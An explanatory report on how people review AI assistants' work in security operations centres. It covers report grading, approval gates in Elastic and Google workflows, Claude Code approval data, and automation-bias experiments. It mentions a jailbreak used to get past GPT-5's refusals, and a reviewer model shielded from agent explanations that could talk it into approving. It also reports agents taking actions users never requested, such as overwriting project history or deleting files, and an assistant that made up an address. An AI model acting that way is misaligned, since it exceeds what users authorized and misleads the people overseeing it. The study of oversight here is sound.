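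Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered every question about reconnaissance, the noisy early stage in which an attacker scans for targets, and GPT-5 scored 90%. Each model's lowest score was 64%, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on how the attacker stole passwords and other credentials, and for GPT-5 on how the attacker communicated with machines already under their control. Both models had their second-lowest score on how the attacker first got in, with 71% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 67% for GPT-5. A reviewer with limited time could start by checking how the report says the attacker got in, since both models were fairly weak on this and later findings may depend on it.

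The researchers also gave four of the models 135 network alerts to classify as real or false. GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of one set of 100 and 97% of another set of 35, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96% and 89%. The smaller set had only five real attacks, and each model missed one of them. Still, both were right about whether an attack had occurred far more often than they got all the details of an attack right, so a correct verdict in a report is weak evidence that its details are correct.

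These scores may overstate how well an assistant would write reports, because the agent's questions specified what to look for, while a report writer has to think of the questions first. GPT-5 also completed all the exercises only after the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules, so an ordinary product might refuse to analyze some evidence. However, the newest models tested date from 2025, and later ones should do better. Memorized answers don't explain the results, since GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly on exercises published after its training data ended.

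Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes gave different results when the researchers repeated a task with identical settings, because one wrong command early on could change everything after it. This suggests that a reviewer can check a report with little effort by generating a second one from a separate investigation and looking first at the points on which the two differ. Reports that agree may still share an error.

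### Whether another model can grade the report

*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) tries to automate the review of SOC reports. The Panasonic researchers drew up a checklist from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. They then built a grader, MESSALA, which rates a report from 1 to 5 on each relevant item and writes comments. It combines one quick overall judgment and one detailed judgment for each item.

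The test used 40 real reports and 10 that a model had written, with 755 ratings in total. The researchers compared the grader's ratings with human ones, usually the average of about three evaluators' ratings. The table shows the correlation, where 1 means the grader and the experts ranked everything in the same order and 0 means no relationship. It also shows the typical error in points, calculated as a root mean square, which gives large errors more weight. The simple prompt used the same checklist without MESSALA's extra steps.

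| Model | Correlation, simple prompt | Correlation, MESSALA | Typical error, simple prompt | Typical error, MESSALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

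Okada and colleagues regard a correlation of about 0.6 as fairly acceptable. It is good enough to suggest which parts of a report need work, but not to decide which reports can skip human review, because with a typical error of nearly a point, an item that experts rate 3 could easily come out as 2 or 4. Even two experienced people who applied a draft of the checklist to ten reports agreed on whether a report satisfied an item for only a little over 60% of the items.

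The comments may be more useful than the scores. The researchers deliberately added errors to 44 good reports. MESSALA's comments clearly identified the problem in 29 reports, partly identified it in 9 and missed it in 6. For the simple prompt, the counts were 16, 15 and 13. The researchers matched the comments to the errors themselves, and MESSALA's reported detection rate of 86% falls to 66% without the partial matches.

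These errors were mostly gaps in reasoning. In one group, for example, the researchers kept the conclusion and the observed facts but removed the explanation connecting them. MESSALA is well suited to finding such gaps because it reads only the report, not the logs. For the same reason, it cannot detect that a sign-in happened an hour earlier than the report states, or that the assistant left out a second computer, unless the report contradicts itself.

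All 40 real reports also concluded that the alert was harmless, so the test provides little evidence about grading a report on a serious attack.

Three practitioners from the researchers' own company compared the two kinds of comments. They rated MESSALA's comments much more specific (4.67 against 2.67) but slightly less accurate (3.67 against 4.00), and one complained that MESSALA made too much of minor issues. When a model did the same comparison on a larger set of reports, it rated MESSALA's comments more accurate. Because of this disagreement, a team should be cautious about using one model to certify another's grading.

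Automatic grading agrees with experts closely enough to help a reviewer, as long as it is only used to point out missing explanations. Grading one typical report on ten items cost about four cents and took just over three minutes, while managers' feedback at the researchers' own SOC took more than half an hour on average. It makes sense to run the grader and have the assistant fill the gaps before a person sees the report, so that the person can spend the half hour reviewing the logs. The person should check the filled gaps with particular care, because a model that has to supply a missing reason may invent one.

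### A review with one false statement and one omission

Suppose an alert reports an unfamiliar sign-in to the account of an employee called Lopez, and an assistant investigates and writes this invented summary:

> At 09:02 UTC, Lopez entered her password on a fake sign-in page. Someone signed in to her account from 203.0.113.45 at 09:07 and opened two messages. The SOC disabled the account at 09:40 and ended its open sessions at 09:41. The recommended action is to reset the password and close the case.

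The table shows the relevant log entries, which the reviewer would have to find among thousands of others.

| Time (UTC) | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Web traffic | Lopez's laptop sends a user name and password to a fake sign-in page |
| 09:07 | Sign-ins | Lopez's account, from 203.0.113.45: success |
| 09:11 | Email | The same session opens two messages |
| 09:16 | Sign-ins | Chen's account, from 203.0.113.45: success |
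| 09:40 | Accounts | Administrator disables Lopez's account |
| 09:41 | Workflow | Request to end Lopez's open sessions: error |

**The reviewer lists what the report should contain before opening the draft.** For this alert, the list might include how the intruder got the password, which accounts and computers they reached, what they did there, whether they still have access, and which of the SOC's countermeasures worked. A team can keep a standard list for each common type of alert.

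The checklist by Okada and colleagues is a good starting point. Its questions include whether the activity is still going on, whether anyone examined related alerts from around the same time, whether each connection succeeded or failed, and whether the observed behavior matches the attack that the alert is designed to detect. Checking that last question could have exposed the draft that named malware without evidence.

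Still without looking at the draft, the reviewer rebuilds the timeline from the original logs, not the extracts that the assistant collected. The choice of search term is important, because a search for "Lopez" returns everything in the summary but nothing about Chen, whose account turns up within seconds in a search for every sign-in from 203.0.113.45 that morning.

This may be a coincidence if the address belongs to a service that many employees use, but somebody needs to find out before closing the case. In general, the reviewer should run at least one search on something other than the name in the alert, such as an address, a device, a file or a period of time.

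The reviewer now reads the draft and first traces the claims that would change a decision. The exact time Lopez entered her password can wait, because nobody would act differently if it were 09:03 instead of 09:02. The claim about open sessions matters much more, because disabling an account doesn't always disconnect someone who is already signed in. The workflow log shows that the request to close those sessions failed, so the intruder may still be reading Lopez's email.

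A reviewer can't trace a claim that something did not happen to a log entry. Instead, the reviewer has to find the search behind the claim and check whether it would have found the activity if it had happened. For example, a search limited to Lopez's account would not be enough to support "no other accounts were affected".

A useful review note records what was checked and what was not. In this case it would read: "Checked all sign-ins from 203.0.113.45, 08:00 to 12:00 UTC, and the workflow log for Lopez. Did not check file downloads." The note takes a minute to write and lets the next shift know where the review stopped. A box marked "reviewed" would suggest that somebody had checked the downloads too.

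The corrected summary includes the sign-in to Chen's account and the failed request, and it recommends ending Lopez's sessions and investigating Chen's account instead of closing the case. Both corrections came from the logs, and editing the draft would not have led to them because it was already clear, plausible and in the right order.

If every review took as long as an investigation, the assistant would save little time. The full procedure is worthwhile when a report will be used to close the case on a possible attack, be sent outside the organization, or cause someone to act. For a routine scan from an outside address, the reviewer may only need to check the one fact that the verdict depends on, such as whether the firewall blocked the traffic.

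### Citations and fluent prose

Linking each sentence to its log entry makes tracing much faster, and buyers should want this feature. But a link shows only that the entry exists. The false sentence in the Lopez summary could link to the 09:41 workflow log entry, which is real but disproves the sentence, and a reviewer who saw the link without opening it would feel reassured. Links also don't help in Chen's case, because an omitted fact has no sentence to link from. A report with a citation after every sentence may therefore look complete even when the reviewer needs to search elsewhere for missing facts.

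Screenshots have a similar limit, because a genuine page can still be irrelevant. Banstola and colleagues observed that analysts in the university SOC became much more willing to use the assistant once its software attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted, since the model could not have made those up. But in the malware case, the assistant looked up the file on VirusTotal, which could confirm that the file was malicious but not that it was on the computer.

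Fluent writing makes a report easier to read, but it can also mislead the reviewer. When a tired analyst writes a report, a vague or clumsy sentence often marks the point where the analyst wasn't sure. A model may write as smoothly about a guess as about a fact, so the reviewer loses that clue. Fluency can mislead automatic graders too. In the test with seeded errors, the grader using the simple prompt tended to give high scores to coherent but poorly justified reports.

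Reviewers sometimes remove the remaining warnings themselves. On 26 of the 108 tickets that Banstola and colleagues studied, the analyst deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty and closed the case as benign. The analyst probably often had a good reason, such as knowing that students regularly use the kind of connection that set off the alert. If so, the report should give that reason in place of the doubt. Otherwise a later reader sees a confident conclusion and can't tell whether the analyst resolved the uncertainty or only deleted the warning.

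## Approving actions while a workflow runs

With run-time approval, a workflow stops before an action and waits for a person to approve or reject it. A reviewer can spend half an hour on an incident report, but someone deciding whether to cut a computer off from the network during an attack may have only a few minutes.

### Elastic's waitForInput step

In Elastic's workflows, this pause is a step called waitForInput. A sample workflow by Erkailo starts whenever an alert arrives. A language model classifies the alert as a true positive, a false positive or in need of investigation, and gives its reasons. The workflow then pauses and shows an analyst the name of the detection rule, the category and the reasons, along with a yes-or-no field and a box for notes. If the analyst answers yes, the workflow opens a high-severity case containing the category and the notes. In shortened form:

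```yaml
- classify:       # a model picks a category and gives reasons
- approval_gate:  # waitForInput
    message: rule name, category, reasons
    answer:  approved (yes/no, required), notes (optional)
- escalate:       # only if approved is yes
    create a high-severity case
```

The message doesn't name the computer, user or address involved. An analyst who reads nothing else has only the model's account of the alert to judge.

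If the analyst answers "no", the sample workflow also ends without opening a case or saving the analyst's notes to one. Yet "no" is the riskier answer here, because wrongly declining a case may leave an attack uninvestigated, while opening an unnecessary one wastes a few minutes.

Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows* contains a better sample workflow for isolating a computer. It opens a case, then searches the logs for the computer's name and has a model classify the results. If the analyst approves, the workflow isolates the computer. Either way, it adds the decision, the notes and the responder's identity to the case, so the next shift can see whether somebody declined and why.

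However, the comment takes the word "isolated" from the analyst's answer, not from the isolation tool's reply, so it can be wrong.

Elastic also offers a simpler step with only Approve and Decline buttons. According to Elastic's *waitForApproval*, when an analyst declines, the step records the refusal and the workflow continues, so the workflow's author has to make the next action conditional on approval. Otherwise, the workflow would isolate the computer even if the analyst pressed Decline. Tests of such a workflow should include pressing Decline.

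A software update can cause the opposite problem. According to Elastic's *waitForInput*, the version of Elastic's software determines where a workflow finds the analyst's answer. Erkailo's sample, written for version 9.4, reads the answer from the older location. On a newer version, its condition would probably never be true, so an analyst could click yes and no case would open.

### Google's playbooks for individual alerts

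Google SecOps can generate a playbook for a single alert, and a person has to start every step in it. According to Google Cloud's *Generate playbooks for alerts with Gemini*, the product automatically attaches a generated playbook to any critical alert that lacks one, and enables it. For less urgent alerts, an analyst can request a playbook. If the alert had no playbook, the product also attaches the new one to future alerts from the same rule. If it already had one, the new playbook starts disabled.

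An enabled playbook of this kind is less autonomous than the word "enabled" suggests. It only gives the analyst a list of steps to execute or skip, whereas an enabled workflow in Elastic acts as soon as an alert arrives, except where its author has added a pause.

This arrangement makes sense for a playbook that nobody has reviewed, because the analyst sees the result of one step before choosing the next, and a bad suggestion has no effect until somebody clicks on it. But it also adds decisions, since 25 alerts a day with an eight-step playbook each would give analysts 200 choices, many of them about harmless lookups.

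Analysts also need to use the feedback buttons carefully, because a thumbs-down disables the playbook for future use. An analyst who only means that the playbook didn't suit the current alert also removes it for colleagues.

Google's rule covers playbooks that AI generates, but not ordinary playbooks that use AI. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* describes how to add an investigating agent to an ordinary playbook and use its verdict to determine the next step. In the example, the playbook closes an alert as a false positive only if the agent's confidence is high, but a true positive leads to steps such as isolating a computer or blocking a user whatever the agent's confidence. If a team sets the agent's step to "Manual", an analyst starts the investigation, but approving the isolation would take a separate step.

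### What the approver sees

The designer of a run-time gate must decide what the approver sees and in what order, who may answer, what happens if nobody answers, whether anyone can undo the action, and what goes into the log.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show the user a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. One prompt showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

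Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the display matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an office agent, and half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor report.csv. The auditor was an approved recipient, but the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

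Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
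| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging it seemed to help further, but with 20 people per display, that difference could be due to chance. When the problem depended on several linked steps, people did equally badly with the last two displays, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

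Even with the best display, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, which is an unusually high share. A SOC analyst who sees one unsafe request in 50 has less reason to expect trouble than the volunteers did.

The order of the information may also influence the approver's answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Elastic advises starting the message with the decision the approver has to make and including the evidence. But its own sample message for isolating a computer starts with the alert, followed by the model's category and reasons, and then the question "Isolate this host?" The message doesn't include the log entries that the model classified.

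Google Cloud's *Create a fallback playbook* describes an approval step that doesn't include a model's verdict. The playbook collects information about the addresses, files and users in an alert, then shows the analyst the question "Is this a True Positive?" The analyst can answer yes, no or that the alert needs more investigation. The question isn't entirely neutral, because the playbook has already added a "HighRisk" tag if an outside service gave something in the alert a high threat score. But the analyst has to look at the data to answer, which takes longer than agreeing with a model's written reasons.

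Hostile content in the material that a model reads can also influence what an approver is shown.

### Who answers, and what happens if nobody does

An analyst can answer Elastic's request in Kibana, the company's web interface, or through a link in the chat service Slack. The Slack links expire after a short time and work only once, but they don't require a login, so anyone who has a valid link can approve the action.

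For this reason, Elastic warns against using the links for workflows that are destructive or hard to reverse. Yet the sample code for waitForApproval posts such links to a Slack channel to approve isolating a computer, which Elastic elsewhere lists as a destructive action. A team that copies the sample should remove the Slack part. The links are on by default, but an administrator can turn them off for the whole installation.

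Programs can also respond through Elastic's API. A log entry marked "approved" is therefore weak evidence that a person made the decision, unless the log also records who or what responded.

Only the first answer to an approval request counts. If a junior analyst approves isolating a computer and a colleague objects a minute later because it runs the payroll, the objection comes too late. Someone then has to release the computer, if that action can be reversed. It would help if the request included instructions for reversing it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action.

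If nobody answers, newer versions of waitForInput time out after 72 hours, and waitForApproval times out after 24 hours. The step then fails and the computer stays on the network. An earlier version of waitForInput waited indefinitely unless the author set a time limit for the whole workflow.

Three days is far too long to leave an intruder on a computer, so the team should set its own time limit and decide what the workflow does if nobody answers. For an ordinary laptop, isolating it after ten minutes without an answer may be reasonable, because an administrator can reconnect it in the morning. For a hospital server, the workflow should probably leave it running and call someone else.

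The log should record who responded, when, what they answered and the message they read. Elastic's sample case comment leaves out the message. If the isolation later turns out to be a mistake, an investigator would need the message to tell whether the approver overlooked a warning or never received one.

### How much work approval creates

The security company Intezer puts the figure for a typical organization at 450,000 alerts a year, or about 1,233 a day (Schonberg, 2026, *Alert fatigue is costing you*). The table assumes that each approval takes three minutes.

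| Share of alerts that need approval | Requests per day | Time per day | Time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 74 minutes | 450 hours |
| 20% | 247 | 12.3 hours | 4,500 hours |
| 100% | 1,233 | 62 hours | 22,500 hours |

If one person works 1,800 hours a year, the 2% case would take a quarter of that person's time and the 20% case would take two and a half people. Erkailo's sample belongs in the bottom row because it pauses for every alert, even those the model classifies as false positives, so it would take more than 12 people. The waitForInput step accepts a condition that would limit it to some alerts, and at this volume a team would have to set one.

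Intezer sells software that investigates alerts automatically, and it claims that its customers need to escalate fewer than 2% of them. Its "typical" organization is also large. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, another vendor, reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day. At that volume, escalating 2% means two requests a day, which take six minutes to review, and escalating 20% means an hour of review. Reviewing every alert would take five hours a day. In the survey, 57% of respondents said that a person reviews every AI verdict before closure.

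The three minutes are an assumption, and people can go faster. Hossain and colleagues measured 39 seconds with a full log, and at that rate 247 requests would take about 2.6 hours. But 39 seconds isn't enough time to call a computer's owner and ask what they were doing.

Daily totals also don't show busy periods. At 247 requests a day, an hour with twice the average number gives one approver 62 minutes of work. The queue then grows unless somebody helps or the approver spends less time on each request.

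### What Claude Code users approve

Some of the most detailed data on approval behavior comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and for a long time it asked permission before most of these actions by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

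Those percentages cover only the prompts that people still see. By then, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Users let agents run without manual approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

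Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That seems plausible, though part of the increase in interruptions is to be expected, since someone who approves every step rarely has to stop one halfway. But participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they approved so readily because they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure.

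Watching and interrupting also suits programming better than security response, because a developer can test code and throw it away before anyone uses it. A workflow disables an account with a single request, which finishes before an analyst can notice and interrupt it.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

An approval rate of 97% would be right if 97% of the requests were harmless, but the rate alone does not measure how many wrong actions an analyst stops. Suppose two analysts each answer 1,000 requests, 30 of which are wrong. One rejects those 30, while the other rejects 30 at random and stops about one wrong action. Both approve 97% of requests, but the first analyst's catch rate is 100% and the second's is about 3%.

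The approval rate also barely changes when an analyst stops paying attention. In the earlier account example, 3% of actions are wrong, and the analyst catches 70% of them and wrongly rejects 2% of correct actions. That analyst approves about 96% of requests. If the same analyst stopped catching any wrong actions, the rate would rise to 98%, a change few managers would notice.

Anthropic acknowledges that most of Claude Code's permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. As evidence that users approve them without reading carefully, it points out that users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that people read plans. But a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't show how many dangerous commands users approve.

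An experiment in the August post provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command.

The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the difference, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have been less careful from the start.

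The testers had less reason to worry than a SOC analyst would, because the code and computers weren't theirs. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to replace the prompts. Even if analysts caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted seven actions that nobody had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let 40% of the unrequested actions through, while 94% of the necessary actions went ahead.

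Some of those approvals may have been deliberate. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. But about a third also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Asking less often didn't make Yan's participants stricter. In a second group, a model approved the routine actions, which cut the prompts from 18 to 10, and people approved 46% of the unrequested actions. A third group set its own rules in advance, mostly chose to have the assistant ask them, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up, so the study shows that people can approve too much without being worn out. It doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a full shift.

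### What replaced some of the prompts

Anthropic first reduced the number of approval prompts with a sandbox, where the agent can run commands without approval but can change only certain folders and contact only approved servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use. A security team can limit a workflow's permissions in a similar way, but it gains less because response workflows are meant to change live systems.

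The second replacement is auto mode, in which a model instead of a person reviews actions. Reading files and editing them within the project need no review. For most other actions, a quick first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders what the first blocked. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026.

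The reviewing model sees the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It found that the reviewer was worse at catching actions that went too far when it also saw the explanations and the results of earlier commands. In Elastic's sample, the human reviewer receives the model's explanation and little else. People may respond differently from models, but Anthropic's result is a reason to show them the evidence as well as the explanation.

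Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester experiment. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The programmer Willison (2026) points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode would still have let 11% through, though he agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

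Real mistakes are harder to catch than planted ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but incorrectly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the model counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

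A security team could make the same mistake with a request to "contain the phishing incident". That request might cover resetting one employee's password, but not necessarily disabling the account that runs payroll. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to production systems.

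## How often reviewers catch errors, and how to measure it

Researchers measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting mistakes and counting how many people accept them, because the catch rate can't be calculated from ordinary approval records. Published rates vary too much for a security team to assume that one applies to its own reviewers, but the team can run the same kind of test on them.

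### Automation bias before language models

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked on a simulated flight task. They followed a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

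Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. They still gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right.

They underestimated the aid, thinking its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. A reviewer can therefore know that an assistant makes mistakes, even overestimate how many, and still accept most of them.

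In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some participants they had to verify every instruction and showed others the word "Verify" beside the instructions. Neither measure made a detectable difference. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

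Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they can still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

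Other experiments give lower figures. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for members of the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four that didn't find the bias tested experts on work that resembled their own, and similar studies that did find it found much less.

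This is a fair reason to expect more from a security analyst than from a student using a joystick, but the radiologists were also experts doing their own job. The effort of disagreeing matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. An approval screen that lets reviewers accept with one click but requires a written reason to reject creates the same imbalance.

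### Wrong verdicts shown to security analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the most relevant experiment, a test of Microsoft's agent for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono works at Microsoft but recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each analyst classified 25 real emails as malicious or not. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and could read its reasons, while a control group of 52 worked without the agent. A third group got the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but didn't know that an agent was involved.

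The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the sample, so Bono fabricated some. For each one, he reversed the agent's verdict on an email and replaced its reasons with those it had given for a similar email. For an attack that imitated a Microsoft 365 message, for example, he used the agent's explanation of why a genuine Microsoft 365 message was harmless. Every queue contained one attack that the agent appeared to have dismissed and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged.

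| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict and got it wrong | Analysts without the agent who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Not malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Attack | Malicious (correct) | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (correct) | 14% | 35% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict caught the error 54% of the time, and they missed nearly three times as many of those attacks as analysts who saw no verdict. They caught false "malicious" verdicts 46% of the time, but the agent made little difference there, since analysts who saw no verdict also misjudged about half of those emails.

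These figures imply that, over a whole queue, analysts with the agent classified about 83% of emails correctly, compared with about 68% for analysts without it. As in Skitka's experiment, average accuracy rose while people became worse at spotting what the automation had missed.

Some of the agreement was reasonable, because Bono had told the analysts that "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, which was true of their queues, and he paid them for speed as well as accuracy. The 46% comes from one decision by each of 56 people, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 34% to 59%. Bono also excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, and a real team may not be able to exclude its least careful reviewers.

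Going by Bono's figures, reviewing the emails that the agent considers harmless could help analysts find substantially more attacks if the agent is often wrong. Bono concludes that there is little benefit in showing analysts these emails, because they will probably agree with the agent. The product already closes them itself. Suppose the agent dismisses one attack in five, as it appeared to do in the experiment. If analysts review only the flagged emails and confirm 88% of the attacks among them, they find 70% of all attacks. If they also review the dismissed emails and catch 54% of the attacks there, they find 81%, but they have to read 25 emails instead of five. If the agent dismisses only one attack in 100, the same extra reading finds about half a percentage point more, which makes Bono's advice much easier to accept.

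The experiment also explains Microsoft's claim that the agent finds 6.5 times more malicious emails. That figure is the increase in attacks confirmed per minute of analyst time, on a sample where the agent made no mistakes. About 83% of the gain came from analysts not reading the emails the agent had dismissed. When Bono assumed a less accurate agent and a larger share of attacks, the figure fell to 3.1.

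Language models can have a similar effect on doctors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Thurner and colleagues want an experiment that compares junior and senior security analysts under time pressure while varying the reasons, sources and confidence levels the model shows. That would help explain the 46%. Bono's design can't, because his analysts had the verdict and the reasons together.

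### Microsoft's trial of Security Copilot

An earlier Microsoft trial is less useful for estimating a catch rate, although it was larger and tested a wider range of work. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 security professionals over the following winter. All participants investigated simulated attacks in Microsoft Defender, answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary. A random half of each group also had Security Copilot.

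| Result with Copilot, compared with the control group | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the multiple-choice questions | 7% higher | 35% higher |
| Time needed for the same accuracy | 23% less | 26% less |
| Key facts included in the summary, out of 15 | 6.95 against 4.67 | 10.6 against 5.9 |

The professionals' improvement came almost entirely from the questions about scripts. The two groups scored the same on the incident questions, and Copilot made professionals 26% slower on the response task, probably because it took more than 20 seconds to open.

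Edelman and colleagues describe no planted errors and don't report separately what people did when Copilot was wrong. The higher scores don't show how often people caught its mistakes. Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and people working alone answer 80. Someone who copied all the assistant's answers would score 90, a clear improvement, but would catch none of its ten mistakes.

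A language model scored the summaries by counting how many of the 15 key facts each contained, but the researchers didn't ask it to look for unsupported claims. A summary with ten key facts and three invented claims would have beaten one with nine key facts and no invented claims. The novices also included more of the facts than the professionals, even without Copilot, so the score may partly reflect how much people wrote.

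People were poor judges of how much the assistant had helped them. Novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only five minutes longer than they did. This gap is partly because many people in the control group gave up, but a team should still be careful about using its analysts' impressions as evidence.

Microsoft has also measured Copilot in live use. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) reports that organizations resolved incidents about 30% faster three months after adopting it, with no significant difference in the first two months. However, wrongly dismissing attacks would also speed up resolution. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, point out that such evaluations don't show how Copilot changes analysts'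 decisions and accountability.

### What analysts checked in a working SOC

Banstola and colleagues studied how reviewers at the university SOC used an assistant in their everyday work rather than in a test. Six analysts used the assistant on the 108 cases between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of those cases. Managers gave access only to experienced analysts, to reduce the chance that someone would miss an error.

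The analysts rarely edited a draft heavily. They pasted 35 of the drafts into their reports word for word. The typical closing report kept 97% of the draft, by a measure of shared wording. The most common edit was to delete the recommended action and leave the analysis unchanged.

The analysts did check some things. In 51 cases an analyst added their own screenshots, and in 12 they looked up a device, a user or other evidence that the assistant had failed to find. In one draft, the assistant invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from.

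Analysts rarely asked such questions. In 91 of the 108 cases, the analyst sent no message after the opening request. But analysts could open the raw result of every search without asking, so they may have checked results without sending a message.

When analysts disagreed with the assistant, they nearly always lowered the level of concern; they raised it in only two cases. In all seven cases where the two reached opposite verdicts, the assistant had called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The published counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts. Since most alerts are harmless, they may have been right every time. But Bono's analysts missed false "harmless" verdicts much more often when they could see the agent's answer.

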